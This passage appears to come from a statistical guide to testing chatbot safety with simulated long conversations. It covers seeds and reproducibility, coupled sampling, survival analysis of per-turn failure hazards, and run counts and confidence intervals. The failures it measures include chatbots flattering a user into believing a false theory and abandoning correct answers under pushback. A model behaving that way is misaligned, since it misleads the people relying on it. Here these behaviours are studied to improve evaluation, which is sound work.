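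Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to fix the problem by training a model, rewarding it for keeping its top two scores further apart. The share of texts that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on arithmetic problems also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. This is the wrong remedy for a tester anyway, because it changes the model being tested.

A quick check of repeatability can mislead. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, texts of 512 tokens gave exactly the same top-two gaps at every batch size they tried, but texts of 384 tokens did not. Studies also disagree on the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The effect probably depends on which kernel the software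 selects for each batch size. A developer who needs exact repeatability should therefore test it on full-length conversations, with the same machines and load as the real test.

### Which hosted models accept a seed or a temperature?

All these remedies require control over the server. A developer who uses a model through a company's API, the interface programs use to send requests, can change only the settings the company offers, and by late 2026 companies offered fewer of them than before.

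Anthropic's newer models mostly reject changes to the temperature, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 already did. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can also return an error when a request sets the temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts all three, because an entry from November 2026 describes what happens to its text when they have non-default values. The entries do not list a seed among the sampling parameters.

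OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that the three settings "will be ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. This is worse for a tester than an error, because someone who sends temperature 0 through such a service may report results "at temperature 0" that came from ordinary sampling.

OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023. Its guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs", for two models of the time. The guide, since archived, also introduced the system_fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the system behind the model. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference for the interface that had the seed, recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects and warns that available settings can differ between models. In *Is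 the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Responses has no seed and that the older interface marks its seed as deprecated. This is a customer's reading of the documentation, not an announcement, so the seed's status is worth checking for the model in question.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, described the seed in late 2025 as a preview feature with "best effort" repeatability and no guarantee. It also said that responses are generally less repeatable when a request sets a higher limit on output length, even with a fixed seed, as we'd expect if every token is another chance to diverge.

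A hosted model that accepts a seed may still produce different conversations when run again with the same seed. Developers can realistically expect exact repeatability mainly from open models they run on their own machines, and in a simulated conversation both speakers have to be repeatable.

### Seeds for debugging and seeds for estimating

Exact repeatability is most useful for finding faults in the testing software. Suppose the surveyor's conversation fails at turn 31, and the developer suspects that the software had cut the early messages, including the target model's warnings. An exact replay lets the developer stop at turn 31 and inspect what the model received. It can also recover information that nobody saved the first time, such as the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose.

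However, a replay can't prove that a repair worked. The repair changes the model's input, so the conversation after it is a new one even with the same seed. If the surveyor's scenario fails in 2% of runs, this new conversation would pass 98% of the time even if the repair had no effect.

Using a single fixed seed is harmful when estimating a failure rate. If the developer gave all 5 runs of each scenario the same seed on a perfectly repeatable system, they would get 40 different conversations, each copied 5 times. Every scenario would fail in either 0 or 5 of its runs, and the 200 conversations would provide no more information than 40.

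A seed that works only partly is harder to notice. The 5 transcripts might share their first few hundred tokens and then diverge because of rounding, so they look like separate runs. But if the opening influences the outcome, the runs are not independent, and treating them as if they were will make the failure rate look more precise than it is.

The remedy is to give each run its own seed, for example the numbers 1 to 200, and to choose the seeds before looking at any results. Someone who can choose the seed afterwards can easily present a transcript without failures. A hosted model without a seed setting also works, as long as the provider draws fresh random numbers for each request.

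Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute for running many seeds. Laban and colleagues found that simulated conversations remain unreliable at that setting. Customers will also usually use the chatbot at a different temperature. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with multiple runs where the budget allows, and using FP32 when a test must rely on a single run at temperature 0.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that testers who sample in BF16 may need substantially more runs to reach the same certainty. Their evidence is weak. They repeated the sampled tests in six configurations per format, and the standard deviation of the average scores was at most 1.9 percentage points on AIME'24 with 16 runs per problem. But with 30 problems and 16 runs each, random sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√480, or 2.3 points.

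The pass/fail outcome of a run that fails with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), whether the randomness comes from the sampler, from rounding or from both. The failure rate and its ordinary uncertainty therefore already include rounding errors that vary from run to run. The exception is an error that shifts the rate in the same direction for every run on one type of machine. More runs on that machine will not average it out, and only runs on different hardware can reveal it.

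### Comparing two models with the same luck

Sharing random numbers can help when the developer wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot fails less often than the old one. For one scenario, let A be 1 if a run with the old version fails and 0 if it passes, and let B be the same for the new version. The uncertainty of the comparison depends on the variance of the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

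The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two versions tend to fail together. Within a scenario, it is zero if the versions use separate random draws. If they share their random numbers and therefore often fail on the same draws, the covariance rises and the variance of the difference falls, and the number of runs needed for a given precision falls in proportion to that variance.

Suppose the old version fails in 4% of runs and the new one in 2%. With independent draws, the variance of the difference between one run of each is 0.0384 + 0.0196 = 0.058. In the best case, the old version also fails in every run where the new one does. The two versions then differ in only 2% of pairs, the variance is 0.0196, and the developer needs about a third as many runs.

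Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out how to do this for language models. At each step, the software draws a random number *g*(*i*) for every candidate token *i* and writes the token with the largest value of

log P(*i*) + *g*(*i*).

If the numbers *g*(*i*) come from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly probability P(*i*), so sampling this way does not change how either model behaves. Coupling means both models use the same *g*(*i*). If their probabilities are identical, they write the same token, and if the probabilities are close, they usually do.

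Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about computer science, with two Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Coupling needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error in the estimated difference. The saving reached 75% for very similar models and was practically zero for very different ones. The method needs no extra computing, but it requires access to the models' token probabilities, and in its present form both models must use the same vocabulary. It therefore suits a developer comparing two versions of its own model, but can't be used for most comparisons between rented models.

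Coupling does not change the expected difference between two failure rates, but it does change some other measures, such as win rates. Suppose a judge compares two replies and names the better one, and two models give the better of two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. With independent draws, the stronger model wins 18% of comparisons, the weaker wins 8% and the rest are ties. With coupled draws, the stronger wins 10% and the weaker wins none. The difference is 10 percentage points either way, but with three or more models, the changes in win rates can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues saw this in a test on 500 chat questions. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent draws, but the original ranked first alone with coupled draws.

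These tests used single replies, and the saving should shrink in long conversations. The same random numbers lead to similar word choices only while both versions are working from nearly the same text. Once one version writes "striking" where the other writes "doubtful", the next random numbers are applied to different candidate words with different probabilities. A number that leads to praise in one conversation may only decide between two prepositions in the other.

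The two versions split early. Even if coupling makes them agree on 99% of tokens, they produce identical 200-token messages only 13% of the time, so almost all of the surveyor's 50 turns would come after the split.

Even for a single model, outputs match little after they first differ. Gond and colleagues ran the same requests alone and in changing batches, then compared the outputs token by token. The outputs often agreed for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but the next matching stretch was usually close to zero tokens long. This comparison is strict, because one extra word shifts every later token out of position even if the meaning stays the same. The random numbers go out of step in the same way. The developer can limit that by starting each message with a new seed, calculated from the scenario, run, turn and speaker, but this realigns only the random numbers, not the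 texts.

The two versions may still share their first few replies, so some covariance could remain if those replies largely decide how the conversation ends. How much remains over 50 turns is unknown. Until someone measures it, the developer should plan for as many runs as independent draws would need, though fewer may be enough.

### What to log when exact replay is impossible

If the developer can't regenerate a conversation exactly, it has to save whatever it might later want to know. A complete record of a run contains:

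- everything each model received and returned at every turn, including the system prompts, the simulated user's private plans and the history after any shortening;
- names, dates and identifiers that the software inserted for this run;
- the exact version of each model, the provider, the time of each request and any code for the provider's system, such as OpenAI's system_fingerprint;
- the settings that the software sent, along with any errors or warnings that came back;
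- the seed, if there was one, and the rule for calculating it;
- the probabilities of the leading tokens, if the provider returns them;
- on the developer's own machines, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the software versions;
- the judge's instructions, input and verdict;
- requests that failed and had to be repeated, and runs that the developer discarded.

The token probabilities are useful even without a replay, because they show where the text could easily have been different. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive that run is to numerical variation, but they have not yet tested this.

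With a complete record, the developer can send the saved conversation up to a chosen turn back to the model and ask for new continuations. This needs some care with models that reason before they answer. According to Anthropic, the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 attaches to its replies works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a colleague sends the surveyor's conversation from an unlinked account, the API removes the reasoning without reporting an error, so the model receives a different input even though the visible messages are the same.

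## How does risk build up from turn to turn?

A failure rate of 2% over 50 turns doesn't show when the failures happen. They might come in the first few messages, spread evenly over the conversation or cluster near the end, and each pattern implies a different risk for a user who continues past 50 turns. Survival analysis, which engineers and doctors use to study when machines break and patients die, also works for conversations.

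### Hazard and survival

Let *T* be the turn at which the first failure of a run occurs. The per-turn hazard, the chance of a first failure at turn *t* if none came before, is then

h(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

The survival probability S(*t*) is the probability that a run gets through turn *t* without a failure. It has to get through every turn up to *t*, so the chances multiply:

S(*t*) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(*t*))

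The failure rate over 50 turns is 1 − S(50). These formulas count only first failures, because a target model that has endorsed the surveyor's theory once may repeat itself.

If the hazard h is the same at every turn, the developer's 2% failure rate over 50 turns means (1 − h)⁵⁰ = 0.98. This gives a hazard of about 0.04%, or one first failure in roughly 2,500 turns. Over 10 turns the failure rate would be 0.4%. Over 100 turns it would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, because doubling the length squares the survival probability.

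Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents that carry out long tasks. He measured task length by the time a human would need and found that a constant hazard per minute fitted the data roughly as well as a more complicated curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. The half-life of the developer's chatbot would be about 1,700 turns, but 50-turn conversations are too short to support that estimate.

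Even the extrapolation to 100 turns depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The three patterns in this table all produce a 2% failure rate at turn 50.

| Per-turn hazard | Failure rate by turn 10 | By turn 50 | By turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*t* | 1.3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Constant | 0.4% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Rises in proportion to *t* | 0.09% | 2% | 7.7% |

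Four failures are too few to tell these patterns apart. The table's rows also don't cover everything that could happen after turn 50. For example, the software might start cutting early messages at turn 60, and the hazard could then jump without any sign of it in earlier turns.

### Runs of different lengths

If every run either fails or reaches turn 50, the share of runs without a failure is enough to estimate S(50). But runs often end sooner without a failure. Suppose the developer lets its simulated users end the conversation, and 166 of the 200 runs stop before turn 50 without a failure, 30 reach turn 50 without one, and 4 fail. Statisticians call a run that ends without a failure censored, because the turn at which it would have failed is unknown.

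The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each censored run for as long as it lasted. Let *n*(*u*) be the number of runs still going at turn *u* without an earlier failure, which are the runs "at risk", and let *d*(*u*) be the number of first failures at that turn. The estimated hazard is *d*(*u*)/*n*(*u*), and the estimated survival probability is the product of the terms 1 − *d*(*u*)/*n*(*u*) up to turn *t*. Turns without a failure multiply the result by 1, so only four turns matter here:

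| Turn | Runs at risk | First failures | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 190 | 1 | 0.53% | 99.5% |
| 22 | 120 | 1 | 0.83% | 98.6% |
| 31 | 80 | 1 | 1.25% | 97.4% |
| 44 | 40 | 1 | 2.50% | 95.0% |

The estimated failure rate by turn 50 is 5%, although only 2% of the runs failed. The failure at turn 44 accounts for almost half of it, because it counts as one in 40 and not one in 200. The estimate is also very uncertain. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this purpose, gives a standard error of

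S(*t*) × √( Σ *d*(*u*) / [*n*(*u*)(*n*(*u*) − *d*(*u*))] ),

which comes to 2.8 percentage points.

Both percentages are valid, but they measure different things. The 2% estimates how often a conversation goes wrong when users leave as these simulated users do. The 5% estimates how often it would go wrong if everyone stayed for 50 turns, assuming the runs that ended early would have had the same hazard afterwards as the runs that went on.

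### When users leave because of the chatbot

That assumption is reasonable when the ending has nothing to do with the conversation, as when a server crashes. It is also fairly safe when the tester fixed the length in advance. The test dialogues in *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), built for models that read text and images, have between 1 and 10 turns, and a dialogue written for four turns ends at turn 4 however the model behaves. Even then, the long dialogues could be about harder subjects than the short ones.

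*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. It recommends two conversations of at most 30 turns for each of 100 personas. Its early simulated users thanked the chatbot profusely and spent a lot of time on pleasantries. To make them more realistic, the developers told them to end the conversation when they expected no more useful information, and many then left in apparent frustration.

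The length of a VERA-MH conversation therefore depends on the chatbot. Belli and colleagues publish message counts for ten models, including 2,063 replies from Claude Opus 4.6 and 2,597 from GPT-4o. If each total comes from the recommended 200 conversations, the averages are about 10 and 13 replies. The simulated users wrote 144 more messages than Opus 4.6 did, and 102 more than GPT-4o did. If the users opened every conversation, each extra message marks a conversation that ended without a reply from the chatbot. The counts can't be used to tell whether the users had found help or given up.

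Surveyors who leave before a failure can bias a Kaplan–Meier estimate in either direction. Suppose 200 surveyors reach turn 10 without a failure. The target model has challenged 100 of them, and they leave. It has flattered the other 100, and 4 of those conversations fail later. The estimated failure rate after turn 10 is 4 in 100, or 4%. If the model would never have told the challenged surveyors that they were right, the true rate with everyone staying is 4 in 200, or 2%. But if the 100 left because the model kept dodging their questions, and 10 of them would have got an endorsement by insisting, the true rate is 14 in 200, or 7%. The recorded departures and failures are the same in both cases, so no formula applied to them can show which rate is correct.

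The raw share of failed runs can mislead a developer who is comparing chatbots. A chatbot that drives its users away by turn 8 has fewer chances to fail, so it may look safer. Early exits can also make a chatbot look less safe. VERA-MH gives its worst rating to a chatbot that offers no crisis resources when they are needed, and a user who leaves early may leave before the reply that would have contained them. For this reason, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) required every conversation to end on a chatbot reply in an earlier version of the test, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

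Bentley and colleagues also stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words, to limit the reading time of the clinicians who rated it. A word limit allows fewer exchanges with chatbots that write longer replies. If user messages are 60 words long, a chatbot that writes 150 words per reply would reach the limit after 19 exchanges, and one that writes 400 would reach it after fewer than nine.

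To deal with early endings, the developer can record who ended each run and why, and publish the share of early endings for each target model. It can also calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates, though these are often far apart. In the example with 166 early endings, the failure rate by turn 50 would be 2% if none of those runs had gone on to fail and 85% if all had. The most informative remedy is to run a second batch in which the simulated user has to stay until turn 50. This removes the censoring but makes the runs somewhat less realistic, since an annoyed surveyor who can't leave may write things that no real one would.

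### Why the pooled hazard falls

The hazard across all scenarios can fall over time even if no single scenario becomes safer. Suppose, as before, that all 4 of the developer's failures came from the surveyor, and that every run continues to turn 50 unless it fails first. If the surveyor's true failure rate is 80% and the other 39 scenarios never fail, the average failure rate is again 2%. If his hazard is constant, it is 3.2% at every turn.

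At turn 1, one run in 40 is a surveyor's, so the pooled hazard is 3.2%/40, or 0.08%. By turn 50, about 79% of the surveyor's runs have failed and no longer count as at risk. Surveyors make up only about one in 190 of the remaining runs, and the pooled hazard has fallen to 0.017%. It has fallen because the vulnerable users have dropped out of the count. A surveyor who has reached turn 50 is in as much danger as he was at the start, but a developer who looked only at the pooled curve might conclude that the chatbot becomes steadier in long conversations.

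When conversations are extended to 100 turns, the surveyor's failure rate rises from 80% to 96%, but the average over the 40 scenarios rises only from 2% to 2.4%. The forecast from the constant pooled hazard was 4%.

Measured hazards often fall in this way. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves, with three user messages per conversation. Of 2,915 conversations in which the first reply was safe, 1,565 had their first unsafe reply at the second turn, a hazard of 53.7%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 had their first unsafe reply at the third turn, a hazard of 16.6%. Some follow-up questions were much harder to handle safely than others. Among conversations with a safe first reply, questions that compared the user with other people drew unsafe replies at the second turn in 79.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% for questions about pharmacies and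 obtaining drugs. The conversations still safe after two turns therefore included a larger share of the easier questions, which alone would lower the third-turn hazard. How much of the fall this explains is unclear, because the third message may also have been easier to handle than the second.

The same problem arose in the debate about AI agents. Ord had warned in a footnote that averaging over easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard, but after later analyses he concluded that agents' hazard declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves behind this conclusion can't support it, because a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curves. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and fitted a Weibull curve. This standard model has a shape parameter that is 1 for a constant hazard and below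 1 for a falling one, and the fitted value was 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same scenario can separate the two explanations. If a scenario has a constant hazard h, one run survives *t* turns with probability (1 − h)*ᵗ*. Two independent runs both survive *t* turns with probability (1 − h)²*ᵗ*, which is also the probability that one run survives 2*t* turns. The equality still holds after averaging over scenarios with different hazards. The developer can therefore compare two shares:

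- the share of pairs from the same scenario in which both runs survive 25 turns;
- the share of single runs that survive 50 turns.

In the surveyor's example, both shares are 98%. If the hazard rises within scenarios, the share of pairs is higher than the share of single runs, and if it falls, the share of pairs is lower. The test needs far more than 4 failures, and the runs must be independent. Runs that share a seed succeed or fail together more often than independent runs do, which looks like a rising hazard.

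Zhao applied a version of this test to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older data set, the evidence was against a constant or falling hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. Zhao also had to assume that a long task is like a short one continued, because no task appears in the data at two lengths. A developer simulating conversations doesn't need that assumption if the judge scores every turn, because the developer can then observe the same run at turn 10 and turn 50.

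If each scenario has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard can fall or stay level from turn to turn, but it can't rise. A clear rise is therefore more informative than a fall, unless the safer runs end earlier.

### First wrong answers under pressure

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to chatbots that give in to pushback. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, and then sent up to eight follow-ups from a fixed set. These included "Are you sure?", claims of expertise, insults, and pretended agreement with the model on a wrong answer. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations that stayed correct through round 8 as censored. The data comprised 36,951 turns.

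Li and colleagues compared several ways to relate the failure time to features of the conversation. A Cox model multiplies the hazard:

h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) · exp(β*x*),

where h₀(*t*) is a baseline of any shape, *x* is a feature such as the length of the message, and exp(β) is the factor by which one more unit of *x* raises the hazard at every turn. An accelerated-failure-time model stretches or shrinks the time until failure:

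log *T* = μ + σε,

where μ depends on the features and ε is random. If a feature lowers μ by 0.7, the typical time to failure halves.

Accelerated-failure-time and Cox models ranked conversations by risk almost equally well. Given two conversations, the best accelerated-failure-time models identified the one that failed earlier in 87.4% of comparisons, and the Cox models did so in 86.1% and 86.8%. Their probability forecasts differed much more. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was about 0.18 for the accelerated-failure-time models and 0.34 for the Cox models. Li and colleagues attribute this to effects that change over the conversation, which a simple Cox model can't represent. But always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the Cox models' worse score is probably due to a problem in how the forecasts were calculated. The comparison is therefore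 weak evidence about which model suits conversations.

The paper's main finding about causes also calls for caution. It measured how much the meaning of each user message differed from the one before, and found that abrupt changes raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But the messages came from eight templates, and the analysis didn't include the type of template. A large change in meaning may only reflect a switch from "Are you sure?" to a message that named a wrong answer. The paper also reports that the total change over a conversation protects against failure. But this total grows with every turn a conversation survives, and elsewhere in the paper the quarter of conversations with the largest total failed earlier, after a median of 4.2 rounds.

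The hazard seems to have risen from round to round. Of 140 held-out conversations, 88 failed, on average at round 5.7. If the hazard had been constant and the same number had failed within eight rounds, the average would have been about 3.9. The later failures could mean that repeated pressure makes the models more likely to fail, or only that the more persuasive templates tended to come later. The study covers only eight rounds, and its messages didn't adapt to the model's replies, so it doesn't cover a surveyor who, 40 turns in, builds his next message on the model's last compliment.

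A conversation can also recover after a wrong answer. In *TAF-MED*, 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third. A hazard doesn't account for such recoveries. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* instead uses a Markov chain, which has one probability for changing from a right answer to a wrong one and another for changing back. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by about 10% over nine turns when the follow-up was simply "Think again". A hazard is the better choice for the surveyor, because one endorsement may be enough for him to send his letter to the journal.

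### Twenty chances to eat a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, modelled on a famous test of children's patience. At each of 20 steps, a model chose between eating one marshmallow, which ended the run and counted as a failure, and waiting for two at the end. Eight models played under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the persona, whether the model saw what others had chosen, and whether it had to question itself before choosing. This produced 84,540 runs at temperature 0.5.

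In total, 14,025 runs failed, or 16.6%. The paper's figure of 17.6% appears to be an average over the conditions. On that basis, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. If the remaining runs had kept failing at that rate, 72% would have failed by step 20, about four times the actual 17.6%. At the other 19 steps, an average of only about 0.7% of the remaining runs failed per step.

The models followed three patterns that can't be seen in the pooled curve. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps, and the hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked at the start and again between steps 14 and 19. Bogdanov and colleagues seem to have sorted the models by eye, and they put Qwen3-235B in the flat group in one place and the early-failure group in another.

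The personas explain a large part of the early peak. The odds of eating at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the peak shrank and the hazard became flatter. The average share of other players whom a model had seen eating sometimes fell over time because of survivorship bias, even though no player could undo eating. Models that had seen many others eat were more likely to eat and leave, so the ones that remained had seen less of it.

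The paper's figure for the median failure, about step 17, can't be right. If half the failures had come that late, the average run would have lasted more than 17 steps, but the reported average is 16.5.

The experiment shows that models can differ in how their hazard changes over time as well as in how high it is, so one chatbot's pattern is a poor guide to another's. But it is weaker evidence about long chats than its size suggests, because the task has no user who reacts and the choice is the same at every step. The software also told each model how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so a late peak may depend on being told that the end was near. The surveyor's conversation has no announced end, and the request for an endorsement becomes more pressing as his belief grows.

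### When turns count as data

Counting turns makes a test look bigger. Suppose that a developer has observed 5,000 turns without a failure. If the hazard is constant, its upper 95% limit is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − h)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so h ≈ 0.06%.

Suppose the 5,000 turns came from 100 runs of 50 turns each. A hazard of 0.06% per turn adds up to a failure rate of 3% over 50 turns. Counting whole runs gives the same limit, because at a failure rate of 3%, all 100 runs would also finish without a failure about 5% of the time. Counting the turns separately therefore adds no information about the failure rate.

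If 480 runs ended at turn 10 and only 4 went on to turn 50, the total would also be 5,000 turns, and the upper limit under a constant hazard would still be 0.06%. But the developer would have only four observations of turn 50. With no failures among those four, the upper limit for the hazard at that turn is 53%. A chatbot that never fails in the first 10 turns and has a hazard of 1% at each later turn would fail in a third of all 50-turn conversations, but there would still be a one in five chance of seeing no failures in these 484 runs.

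Turns can be counted as data only within stretches of the conversation where the hazard is roughly constant. The developer can divide the 50 turns into bands of ten and report, for each band, how many runs entered it, how many turns they contributed and how many first failures occurred. A failed run contributes turns only up to its first failure. In the earlier example with 166 early endings, the last band would show about 40 runs and one failure, so a reader could see how little evidence the test provides about the end of a long conversation with the surveyor.

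## How many runs are needed to estimate a failure rate?

The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. For a small failure rate *p*, it takes about 3/*p* runs to be fairly sure of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the rate with a typical error of a quarter of its value takes about 16/*p* runs. Distinguishing a model that fails at rate *p* from one that fails half as often takes about 47/*p* runs of each model.

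| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs for a typical error of 25% | Runs per model to tell it from half the rate, with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 304 | 900 |
| 2% | 149 | 784 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,584 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15,984 | 47,000 |

These numbers assume independent runs. Either all of them come from one scenario, and *p* is its failure rate, or each comes from a new scenario drawn at random, and *p* is the average rate. In both cases, the number of failures X in *n* runs follows the binomial distribution:

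Pr(X = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs fail.

The developer's 200 conversations aren't fully independent, because each scenario was used for five of them. If failures cluster in a few scenarios, the developer learns less about users in general from these conversations than from 200 independent ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models in games, trials shared prompts and histories, and intervals that accounted for this were typically about four times as wide as intervals that didn't. The calculations below treat the 200 conversations as independent, so their ranges are probably too narrow.

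### Seeing at least one failure

A run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

At a failure rate of 1%, the result is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs. A 50% chance requires 69 runs, and a 99% chance requires 459.

Five runs of one scenario are too few to find a rare failure reliably. If the surveyor's scenario fails in 2% of runs, five runs have a 9.6% chance of including at least one failure. That chance reaches 95% only if the scenario fails in at least 45% of runs. Five runs per scenario can therefore catch a persona that the chatbot handles badly about half the time, but will usually miss one that it handles badly only occasionally.

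Large public test sets have the same problem when the failure rate is lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that produces harmful output at a rate of 0.1% would get through such a set without a harmful answer. This would happen 73.1% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, and about 12% of the time even on the largest set in the paper's review, which has 2,100 prompts.

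The formula applies to the failures that the judge reports. If the judge detects only 80% of real failures, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the developer needs 373 runs instead of 299.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that all 200 conversations had passed. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the failure rate works like the limit for the hazard: it is the rate at which *n* runs would all pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives

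*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A simpler version follows from taking logarithms, which gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It errs slightly on the cautious side, because ln(1 − *p*) is always a little further below zero than −*p*. The error matters only in very small tests:

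| Runs, all without failure | One-sided 95% limit | 3/*n* | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1.83% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.71% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided limit allows 5% at one end. Since −ln(0.025) is 3.69, the two-sided limit is about 3.7/*n*. A developer who would have reported a two-sided interval if some runs had failed should also report one if none did. Switching to 3/*n* only when no runs fail can make the reported intervals miss the true rate slightly more than 5% of the time.

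The limit does not mean that the rate has a 5% probability of being above 1.5%, because that probability also depends on an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If the developer considers all rates from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, the limit after 200 clean runs happens to be almost the same, at 1.48%.

A result of zero failures is easier to use if the tolerance was set in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, set the acceptable rate of false alarms at 20%. A check of 20 components produced no false alarms, which put the upper limit on the rate at 13.9%. The protocol passed because this limit was below the tolerance. The paper does not claim that false alarms never happen.

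For a tolerance of 1%, the developer would need 299 runs without a failure. A good chatbot can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass only 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 runs, and the chatbot with a rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time. The developer must choose between the plans before the first run, because adding runs after a failure changes the test's error rate and requires a proper stopping rule.

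### The interval around 4 failures in 200

Most introductory courses teach the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. It treats the observed share p̂ = X/*n* as if chance errors followed a bell curve around the true rate:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* ).

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. With 4 failures in 200 runs, it is 0.99 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.1% to 3.9%.

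Both ends of the interval are too low. A true rate of 0.1% is just inside it, but at that rate a test of 200 runs would produce 4 or more failures only about once in 18,000 tests. The interval
excludes a true rate of 4.5%, which would produce 4 or fewer failures about 5% of the time. Both errors occur because the interval is symmetrical around 2%, while the number of failures can't fall below zero and its distribution has a long upper tail.

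The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. For every candidate rate *p*, it asks whether the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, using the standard error that would hold if *p* were true:

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ).

The interval contains every *p* that passes. A candidate of 5% has a standard error of 1.54 points, so the observed 2% is 1.95 standard errors away and 5% just gets in. A candidate of 0.1% has a standard error of only 0.22 points and is 8.5 standard errors away. Solving the inequality gives, with *z* = 1.96,

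( p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

For 4 failures in 200, the result is 0.8% to 5.0%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself, which is why people call it exact. Its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer would have that probability. Software usually finds the two ends from the Beta distribution, with the formulas that *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) writes out:

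- lower end: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(X, *n* − X + 1), or 0 if there were no failures;
- upper end: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(X + 1, *n* − X), or 1 if every run failed.

For the developer, these are 0.5% and 5.0%.

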